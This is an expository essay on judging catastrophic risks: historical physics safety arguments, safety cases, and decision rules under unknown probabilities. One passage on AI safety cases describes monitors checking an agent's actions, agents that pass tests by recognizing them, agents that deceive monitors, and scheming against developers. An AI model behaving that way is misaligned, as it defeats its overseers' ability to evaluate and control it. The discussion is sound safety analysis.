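Popular accounts often put the wartime estimate of the risk at three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) traces this figure to an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number, and LA-602 contains no probability. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far,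 far too large".

Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so he may have believed that a risk of about three in a million to everyone on Earth was barely acceptable for the sake of the bomb. But the figure is not evidence of how large the risk was.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and other accounts give 5 or 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction.

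Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the mistake to the bomb's lithium fuel. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, the form the designers expected to react. The rest was lithium-7, which they had treated as mostly inert, but it reacted too. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model because the designers understood the theory but left out a reaction. However, the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact reasons for the miscalculation were still classified.

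The United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of its own military personnel. Fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September. Some of the islands remained uninhabitable for years.

The laboratory that designed this bomb had also produced the ignition argument, and an error of two and a half times would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. But the Bravo forecast was a best guess, which could be wrong in either direction, while the ignition argument used assumptions that made the air seem more dangerous than it was. An argument that overstates the danger can survive quite large errors in its inputs. It can still fail if it omits something important, and Bravo is a worrying precedent because excellent physicists made that mistake even though they knew that lives were at stake.

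### The Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to smash protons together at energies of up to 14 trillion electron volts (TeV). According to some speculative theories, such collisions could create microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one might settle inside the Earth and swallow it.

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the atmosphere in collisions of more than 100 TeV, and the Earth's survival is usually cited as evidence that the collider is safe. But a cosmic ray strikes a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the planet. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a few of their products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap them.

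A similar argument about an earlier collider had contained an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, two groups of physicists studied whether it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. From the observed rate of exploding stars, Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million over ten years. They added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this did not follow, because a bound of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 1 over 500 million years, which is compatible with almost certain destruction.

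The other group initially described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". For a population of six billion, that bound allows up to 600,000 expected deaths. The group withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it. He also stressed that these numbers were upper limits supported by the astronomical data, and that the real risk might be far lower or zero. The group based its confidence mainly on theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets don't exist.

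Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far more than 2 in a billion. Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw: the argument had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. This was even more reassuring than the original answer, so a high chance of a flaw in an argument need not mean a high chance of disaster.

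*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) argues for the LHC's safety in layers, so that each layer would still hold if the one before it failed.

- A microscopic black hole should evaporate almost instantly, in something like 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted this evaporation, and physicists have since derived it in several different ways.
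- Suppose black holes don't evaporate. Most would begin with an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, which have both survived. A black hole could escape this argument by losing its charge, but it would do so through the same kind of quantum process that makes it evaporate. One that became neutral and never evaporated would be very strange.
- Suppose such strange black holes exist anyway. How fast they grow depends on the distance below which gravity spreads into extra dimensions and becomes stronger. If that distance is under about 20 nanometers (billionths of a meter), a black hole could not grow significantly within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is over about 1.5 nanometers, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

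The last two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls under at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible inside the stars, which makes it harder to show safety. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Such a figure is meaningless as an estimate of the overall risk, because the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong must be far greater.

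Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it should settle the matter. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They assumed, generously in their view, that the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it was flawed then had to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds to assume a figure that low.

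This criticism is a fair reason to ask for more work, but it probably makes the collider look riskier than it was. A mistake about dense stars would not affect the argument from evaporation. If each of the three layers had a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. The chance of disaster given that triple failure could then be as high as 15% without exceeding the limit. There is also reason to think it is much lower, because the collider could make black holes only if there were extra dimensions of a suitable size.

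The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the layers are independent. A deep misunderstanding of gravity might undermine several of them at once, just as one blind spot can affect every test of a technology. Giddings and Mangano reduced this danger by basing their growth calculations on how matter behaves at larger distances, where experiments have tested the physics well.

The collider has run for years, and its detectors have found no microscopic black holes. This is better evidence than the Earth's survival, because if the collider had made harmless black holes, people would have been alive to detect them. But it applies only to the energies reached so far, and the safety argument has to be redone for each more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, and considered several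 ways black holes could form in space that earlier work had not covered.

### Safety cases

Most technologies are too complicated to be shown safe by a single theoretical argument. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power combine theory, tests and operating rules in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. A critic can attack any of these, as in this invented safety case for an AI agent that writes software.

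| Part | Example | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not cause a catastrophe while the company's own staff use it over the next six months | The company also plans to sell it to the public |
| Argument | A monitor checks every action, and staff can stop the agent in time | The agent may do the damage before anyone responds |
| Evidence | The monitor caught 99 of 100 attacks that testers planted | The planted attacks were easier to spot than real ones would be |

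A safety case can use test results without treating them as proof. For example, an AI agent might pass its tests because it recognized them, but a monitor could still stop it from doing harm, unless the agent could deceive the monitor in the same way.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind were among the organizations working on safety cases for frontier AI. DeepMind's researchers drafted part of one on scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its developers. OpenAI followed in September 2026, after a run of security incidents, with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, should continue without structured safety documents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those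 in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's proposed guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do, live monitoring, and limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested before training has to stop, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

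These guidelines covered training but not the use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now had to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use and again before public release. In September, the blogger Zvi had judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if fully carried out, though he didn't know whether it would be enough. That seems right, since requiring someone to write a safety argument does not ensure that the argument is good.

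The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British patrol plane. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review published in 2009, found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger, which was fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. Instead, the people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document this. The contractor had left unresolved about 40% of the hazards it identified.

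This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the experiment on separately written programs, later argued that safety cases encourage it, because engineers have to show that a system is safe when they should be looking for ways it is unsafe. The danger is presumably greater at an AI company, where the people who write the case may also want to release the model before a competitor does.

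Defenders reply that a good safety case includes a search for faults. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021, requires its users to list reasons for doubting the argument, answer them, and record whatever risk remains. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming the system was safe. Even with these changes, critics may still miss an important fault, especially if they work for the same company as the case's writers and share its assumptions.

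A safety case can also look convincing when nobody responsible for the decision understands it. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warned in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is becoming more likely as companies hurry and AI systems write more of the documents. They propose assessing the decision-maker's understanding directly. She would have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it, and revise it when the facts change. She would have to do the same for the system, the decision, and the way she framed the decision. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

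The proposal also calls for a list of "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are false but true enough for the decision. The exaggerated fusion rate in LA-602 was one, because it could only overstate the risk of igniting the air. The false assumption that lithium-7 would contribute little at Castle Bravo understated the danger, and a reviewer who had to justify it might have asked for a measurement.

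Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that they could apply it to both, and that it led them to change the robot company's system as well as its safety case. But they played the roles themselves and had not yet given any decision-maker the tests of understanding, so it is still unknown whether those tests would reveal a manager who had merely learned the right answers.

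The best defense of safety cases may be that people argue that technologies are safe anyway, and a written argument is easier to challenge. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom could find mistakes in the case for RHIC because the physicists had published their reasoning, whereas nobody can check how Compton arrived at three in a million. Outsiders can only challenge a case they can read. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI developers do not currently give their customers safety cases for general-purpose models, so a company that builds such a model into a dangerous machine has to argue that the machine is safe without a safety case for the model.

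## Rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown or disputed

Tests and safety arguments can narrow the range of probabilities consistent with the evidence, but they seldom reduce it to one number. In the release example, experts still put *p* anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and the developer still has to release, wait or abandon. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for such choices, and with her payoffs, different rules can lead to each of the three decisions.

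### Expected value with a best guess

She could settle on a best guess for *p* and maximize expected value as before. Let *w*(*c*, *s*) be the payoff of option *c* if the world is in state *s*, which in the example is either "safe" or "dangerous", and let π(*s*) be the probability of that state. She chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ π(*s*) *w*(*c*, *s*)

where Σ means adding up over all the states. With a best guess of 1%, she releases.

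Savage's theorem about consistent choices is the main argument for this rule. The rule also weights a disaster in proportion to its size and likelihood. But the developer treats a guess as a measurement. She releases if she estimates the risk at 1% and waits if she estimates it at 3%, and it is hard to defend either figure over the other when the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 200.

### Judging options by their worst outcomes

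The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. Under maximin, the developer values each option by its lowest payoff,

min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)

and picks the option for which this is highest. If the technology is dangerous, releasing costs her 1,000 and waiting costs 500 on average, while abandoning always gives 0. She therefore abandons, and in return she gets a guarantee that she will not end up below 0.

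Maximin and similar rules were popular until the mid-1950s, when economists noticed how strange their consequences could be. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined a New Yorker with two job offers. One job is tedious and badly paid but local. The other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she has to stay in New York, however safe the flight is and however much she wants the better job, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street.

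Harsanyi traced the problem to a lack of continuity. A tiny change in a probability shouldn't reverse a choice between very different options, but under maximin it can, if the change makes a disaster possible that was previously impossible. The developer would release her technology if *p* were exactly zero but abandon it if *p* were one in a trillion.

His target was the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, these people know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own characteristics or circumstances. Rawls thought they would use maximin. He did not recommend it for everyday life, though, and he gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

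- The people choosing have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- They care little about anything they might gain beyond what maximin guarantees them.
- The other options could turn out in ways they could hardly accept.

The flight to Chicago fails the first two conditions, because airlines have long safety records and the traveler cares a lot about the better job. But Harsanyi also argued that maximin gives sensible results only where expected value gives the same or nearly the same results. The release example supports this claim. Suppose the developer cares so little about the benefits that a successful release is worth 1 instead of 100, and a delayed one is worth 0.9. Rawls's conditions might then hold, and she abandons under maximin. She also abandons under expected value if *p* is above about 0.18%.

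A follower of Rawls could reply that someone with no basis for estimating *p* can't know that it is above 0.18%. That is true, but she needs only a rough judgment that *p* is above about one in 550, which is easier to defend than an exact figure. Her original payoffs don't meet the second condition, because abandoning the technology means giving up benefits worth 100, and she would give up even more if it could have ended a disease.

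In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a way to make maximin less gloomy. The developer picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express her pessimism, and values each option at

α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff)

When α is 1, this is maximin. In the release example, releasing is worth 100 − 1,100α and waiting is worth 90 − 590α. These are the expected-value formulas with α in place of *p*, so a developer who gives the best and worst outcomes equal weight acts as if the technology had a 50% chance of being dangerous. A developer would release only if her α were below about 2%. This is worrying because α describes her temperament, and learning more about how likely the danger is would give her no reason to change it.

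### Minimax regret

Savage also suggested a rule for people without probabilities. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight:

regret of *c* in state *s* = [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*)] − *w*(*c*, *s*)

where *d* runs through all the available options, including *c*. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the technology is safe, abandoning it falls 100 short of releasing it. If it is dangerous, releasing falls 1,000 short of abandoning and waiting falls 500 short. The largest regrets are therefore 1,000 for releasing, 500 for waiting and 100 for abandoning, and she abandons.

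This rule gives the same result as maximin but for a different reason, since it counts a missed benefit as a loss. If a safe technology were worth 2,000 when released at once and 1,800 after a year, she could lose 2,000 by abandoning it. She would then wait under this rule but still abandon the technology under maximin.

This calculation doesn't use the experts' estimates. To include them, she can treat each value of *p* in their range as a state and the expected value at that *p* as the payoff. At 0.1%, releasing is best and abandoning falls 98.9 short. At 20%, abandoning is best, releasing falls 120 short, and waiting falls 28 short. These are each option's largest regret in the range, and waiting has the smallest, so she waits.

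The best objection to the rule is that an option she rejects can change her choice among the others. Suppose she could also abandon the technology and build a defense against it. This would gain 480 if the technology is dangerous and other people need protection, and lose 20 if it is safe. At a *p* of 20%, the defense has an expected value of 80, which raises the regret of each of her original options by 80.

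| Option | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Wait and test | 9.5 | 108 | 108 |
| Abandon | 98.9 | 80 | 98.9 |
| Abandon and build a defense | 118.4 | 0 | 118.4 |

Before anyone mentioned the defense, she was going to wait, but now she abandons the technology without building the defense. It seems odd that a plan she rejects should stop her from testing it. One can justify the rule by saying that the defense shows how much she could have achieved, so achieving less is a real shortfall. But then whoever lists the options has a good deal of power over the decision, because they can change it by adding options that nobody will choose.

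### The worst expected value over a set of probabilities

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, kept Wald's caution but applied it to probabilities instead of outcomes. The developer starts with a set *C* of all the probability assignments *P* that her evidence leaves open. She works out an option's expected value under each, and judges the option by the lowest:

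min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*w*(*c*)]

where E*ₚ* is the expected value calculated with *P*.

Judging bets by their worst expected value accounts for the common preference for the urn with a known mix in Ellsberg's two-urn bets. The chance of drawing red from the unknown urn could be anything from zero to one, so a $100 bet on red has a worst expected value of $0, and so does a bet on black. The same bet on the known urn, which is half red and half black, has an expected value of $50.

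Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory differs from Savage's in its treatment of hedging. If someone lets a fair coin choose her color for the unknown urn, her chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. The toss therefore turns two bets worth $0 each into one worth $50. In standard theory, a coin toss between two equally good bets can't be better than either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced this condition with a weaker one that permits a preference for hedging. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet their conditions chooses as if she judged each option by its lowest expected value over some set of probabilities.

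The rule also avoids Harsanyi's objection. If the New Yorker thinks the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million, she can assume the worse figure and still take the job in Chicago.

In the release example, a higher *p* makes both releasing and waiting worse, so the worst expected values always come from the top of the range. At 20% they are −120 for releasing and −28 for waiting, so the developer abandons. Estimates below 20% do not affect her choice. Even if ninety-nine experts said 0.1% and one said 20%, she would still abandon unless she left the one who said 20% out of the set.

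A less severe version applies Hurwicz's weights to the best and worst expected values in the range. Farber points out that someone who uses it guards against losing a large benefit as well as against disaster. With α at one half, releasing is worth −10.6 and waiting is worth 30.7, so the developer waits.

Another way to soften the rule is the smooth ambiguity model that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed. They object that a set of probabilities mixes up what people believe with how cautious they are. If one developer uses a range that stops at 5% and another uses one that stops at 20%, nobody can tell whether the second has worse information or more fear. In the smooth model, she gives each candidate value of *p* a weight μ(*p*), which expresses how credible she finds it. She then values an option at

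Σ μ(*p*) φ(expected value of the option at *p*)

where φ is an increasing function. If its graph is a straight line, she is simply averaging over the candidates. If it bends downward, a low expected value hurts her more than an equally high one helps, and she prefers options whose expected value doesn't depend much on *p*.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive −*e*^(−*ax*)/*a* as one choice of φ, where a larger *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the developer considers only 0.1% and 20% and finds them equally credible. With *a* close to zero, she values waiting as much as a certain gain of 30.7. That value falls to 14.4 when *a* is 0.01. When *a* is 0.05, waiting is as bad as a certain loss of 14.2, so she abandons. As *a* grows without limit, the model approaches the worst-expected-value rule.

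The model neatly separates belief from caution, but its main difficulty, as Farber notes, is that people have to put numerical weights on the candidate probabilities. Someone who can't say how likely the danger is may also be unable to say how credible each estimate is.

### Three rules and three decisions

The table applies three of the rules to the release example. The first column uses the best guess of 1%, and the other two use the full range from 0.1% to 20%.

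| Option | Expected value at 1% | Worst expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 89 | −120 | 120 |
| Wait and test | 84.1 | −28 | 28 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 98.9 |
| Choice | Release | Abandon | Wait |

Three developers with the same payoffs and the same experts could make three different decisions, each by following a respectable rule. A developer eager to release could pick the rule that allowed it. It would therefore be sensible to commit to a rule before anyone knows which decision it leads to.

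The decisions also differ in how easily they change. The first developer switches to waiting if her best guess rises above 2%. The developer who looks at worst expected values switches from abandoning to waiting if the top of the range falls below about 15%. The developer who minimizes regret keeps waiting until the top of the range rises above about 32%.

Minimax regret is not a natural compromise, though. If the loss from a dangerous release is 10,000, which is closer to a real catastrophe, the largest regret from waiting is 928, compared with 89.9 from abandoning. The developer now abandons under both rules that use the whole range, but waits if she uses a best guess of 1%.

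### Whether degrees of belief should be sharp

Some philosophers think a set of probabilities is the only honest way to describe certain beliefs. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste is hard to say, and more computing power would not help. The philosopher James Joyce and others hold that a precise probability is unreasonable when the evidence is this unspecific, and Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, calls assigning one "the sin of false precision".

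Elga disagrees, and his argument uses two bets, which someone offers one straight after the other.

| | If it rains tomorrow | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both would be foolish. Nobody with a precise probability of rain would refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But suppose a person's probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected value of −$5 at the top of the range, and bet B has one of −$7.50 at the bottom, so she seems to have a reason to refuse each bet.

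Elga considered several ways to prevent this and rejected them all. The bettor could act as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then she might as well have had a precise probability. She could become more confident of rain when she refuses bet A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. Or refusing bet A could commit her to taking bet B, but then someone with the same beliefs who had never heard of bet A could refuse bet B while she could not, even though they faced the same choice. Elga concluded that a perfectly rational person's probabilities are always sharp.

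Isaac Levi, who helped develop the theory of imprecise belief, accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld, another defender of the theory, had heard that General George Marshall called anyone who refused both sides of such a bet a coward, and replied that he was sure cowards may be rational.

Other critics found a gap in the argument. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends the worst-expected-value rule against it, and Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016) works through the numbers. The person knows that bet B is coming. If she has taken bet A, she will take bet B, because taking it guarantees her $5 and refusing it leaves her with a worst expected value of −$5. If she has refused bet A, she will refuse bet B too. Her choice about bet A is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets.

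In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that the rule escapes his criticism, but added that people who follow it sometimes have to pay to avoid relevant information.

A variation on his bets shows how someone who judges bets by their worst expected value can end up paying to avoid information. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides it, then offers her a bet that wins $15 if it landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. The bet has an expected value of $2.50, so she wants to take it. But first, a friend who knows both the coin and the weather will tell her whether they "match", meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain. She knows only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%. If they match, the chance of heads equals the chance of rain, so the bet's worst expected value is −$7.50. If they don't match, the chance of heads equals the chance of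 no rain, which is between 20% and 90%, so the worst expected value is −$5. She will therefore refuse the bet whatever her friend tells her. Since she can foresee this, her rule implies that she should pay up to $2.50 to keep her friend quiet.

This result is troubling for a rule meant to guide decisions about dangerous technologies, because much of the decision is whether to gather more information. However, it arises in a contrived case where the friend's answer ties a known chance to an unknown one, which an ordinary safety test doesn't do.

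Mahtani has a different objection to the critics' replies. The replies assume that the person can predict what she will do about bet B, but Mahtani argues that she can't, because people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably. Bradley and Steele (2014) maintain in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that such people can make reasonable sequences of choices and that Elga assumes too much about rationality. Roberts (2013) holds in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise belief is a vague one, presumably in the way that "tall" has no exact cutoff.

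Even if Elga is right, his argument would not help the developer much. He says that different sharp probabilities may be rational on the same evidence, so one expert could estimate 0.1% and another 20%, and both could meet his standard. His argument is about one person's beliefs, but the developer's range comes from disagreement among several experts.

### Whether a range hides a judgment

People who give a range of probabilities to avoid false precision still have to act, and their actions may imply a single probability. In the release example, judging options by their worst expected value is equivalent to setting *p* at 20%. Applying Hurwicz's weights to the range with α at one half is equivalent to setting *p* at 10.05%.

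Minimax regret can work in the same way. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, discuss a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat her aggressively, knowing only a range for the probability that she is ill. If the treatment would neutralize the disease, the doctor minimizes the largest regret by acting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range. A developer who could only release or abandon would likewise act as if *p* were 10.05%, and would abandon because releasing stops being worthwhile at 9%.

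The ends of the probability range are also judgments, and they may need to be as precise as a best guess. The developer who compares options by their worst expected values abandons the technology if the highest expert estimate is 16%, but waits if it is 14%. A committee could reverse her decision by leaving the expert with the highest estimate off the panel, without anyone on the committee having to state a probability.

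Still, a range can express things that a single number can't, such as the attitude behind the usual choices in Ellsberg's bets. Elga's errata also mention Sarah Moss's example of a person who always bets using the midpoint of her range, but whose pattern of bets no precise probability would explain. A range also shows other people how much the experts disagree, and therefore how much they may gain from further research.

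It is probably best to publish both the range and the value of *p* that would justify the decision. A developer who abandons the technology would then have to say she is acting as if *p* were above 15%, and others could challenge that.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

All of these rules require the developer to list the states the world might be in, but the failure that matters may be one that nobody has thought of. Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent faced a version of this problem when they described the American central bank as weighing three theories of the economy from 1960 onward. Researchers had not yet developed two of the theories in 1960, so the bank could not have had an opinion about them. Cogley and Sargent gave each one a starting probability of 1%.

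Dominitz and Manski think people often can't form credible probabilities for unforeseen events. They propose that the decision-maker give each state of the world a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how far she considers it a possibility. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so she can take one state more seriously without taking another less seriously. Other economists have instead put a probability on "something unforeseen" and estimated its payoffs.

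She then multiplies each regret by its state's degree of membership. Suppose the developer treats only the two extreme estimates, 0.1% and 20%, as states. If both have full membership, she waits, as before. If she lowers the membership of the 20% estimate below about 0.08, she releases. If she instead lowers the membership of the 0.1% estimate below about 0.28, she abandons.

Dominitz and Manski also add a "residual state" that covers every possibility nobody has listed. Its payoffs are unknown by definition, but the decision-maker may be able to set limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another. They present the precautionary principle as one such assumption, that surprises mostly count against the riskier option. For instance, the developer might think that an unlisted surprise could make waiting up to 1,000 worse than abandoning, but never better. If both estimates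 had full membership again, she would abandon if the residual state's degree of membership were above about 0.1.

The method works better with some rules than with others. Under expected value, if the list of states is finite, the developer can divide the degrees by their total to get ordinary probabilities, so she gains nothing unless she includes the residual state. Under maximin, the method can give absurd results. If all the payoffs are positive, a state with zero membership has a weighted payoff of zero, the lowest of all, so a state she considers impossible determines how she ranks the options.

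Dominitz and Manski concede that people may find it hard to give the residual state a degree of membership, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers find the idea useful. The difficulty is serious because the developer would wait if the degree were 0.05 and abandon if it were 0.2, and it isn't clear what evidence she could use to choose between them.

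## Precaution against a catastrophe of unknown probability

In the release example, the developer loses 1,000 if the technology is dangerous. A real developer may not know how bad a disaster could get, and her expected loss may then depend mostly on the outcomes she knows least about.

Suppose that if the technology is dangerous, the loss is 1,000 with a probability of 90%, 10,000 with a probability of 9%, 100,000 with a probability of 0.9%, and so on. Each loss is ten times as large as the one before and a tenth as likely, so each adds 900 to the expected loss. Because there is no largest loss, the total has no limit. The developer has to ignore losses above some size, and the cutoff she chooses affects her decision. The last column assumes that she can only release or abandon the technology.

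| Largest loss she counts | Expected loss if dangerous | She releases if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 2,700 | 3.6% |
| 1 billion | 6,300 | 1.6% |

If a loss ten times as large were instead a hundred times less likely, the expected loss would be 1,100, and losses above 10,000 would account for only 11 of it. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up expected gains and losses, works well when large losses become unlikely this quickly. When they don't, the answer depends on the estimates for the largest losses, which have the least evidence behind them.

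### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this problem is hard to avoid when people must learn about extreme outcomes from limited experience.

1. An extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have little. A standard formula puts its value at *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption, with today's level set to 1, and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, people who have lost 90% of their consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do today.
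2. Write future consumption as *e*^*Y*, so that *Y* is its growth. The value of an extra unit is then *e*^(−η*Y*), which rises exponentially as *Y* falls.
3. Suppose *Y* follows a bell curve with a known spread. Very low values of *Y* become unlikely so fast that the expected value of an extra unit is finite.
4. In fact nobody knows the spread, and people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that might be correct gives a curve with a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks relatively slowly, here only as a power of its size.
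5. The exponential rise in step 2 eventually outpaces this slow decline, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite.

The tail can fatten a lot in step 4. The chance of a result at least five standard deviations below average is about one in 3.5 million if the spread is known, but about one in 3,700 if someone has to estimate the spread from ten observations. More data would reduce the difference, but no finite amount would remove the fat tail.

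Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost everything they have for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman put a floor under consumption instead of taking the result literally, and he based the floor on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilization. If η is 2 and they value avoiding it at 100 times their yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit in the worst case is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1% and the extra unit is worth about a million times what it is worth today. His dismal theorem is that the expected value of an extra unit grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

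Weitzman called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" for cases where the possible loss has no known limit. He also thought it might make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary in such cases. Someone who maximizes ordinary expected value and admits she doesn't know the spread of possible outcomes already has a reason to fear ambiguous risks more than measured ones.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, another economist, accepted the mathematics but thought it applied to few real problems. He developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem holds only if people regard zero consumption as infinitely bad, and he used a killer asteroid to show how strange this is. People who held that view would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect the asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000).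 Real societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Even with a fat tail, the expected value of an extra unit in Nordhaus's simplified version is infinite only if η is at least 1 plus a number that measures how quickly severe declines become rarer. He estimated this number from the worst economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates were between about 2 and 4.5. If it is 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people usually show. This evidence is limited, though, because every country in the data had other countries to trade with and borrow from while it recovered. A global collapse would be different, and the data don't include one because none has happened.

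Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not involve a choice between policies. An enormous expected loss matters to a decision only if some option would change it. If an asteroid were equally likely to hit no matter what the developer did, it would lower the value of all her options equally and should not affect her decision.

Weitzman had answered the earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting the loss or cutting off the tail, but the result is then a very large number that depends on the limit or cutoff they chose. He wanted economists to report how much their results changed under different assumptions about the extremes. He did not conclude that people should abandon cost-benefit analysis or expect disaster.

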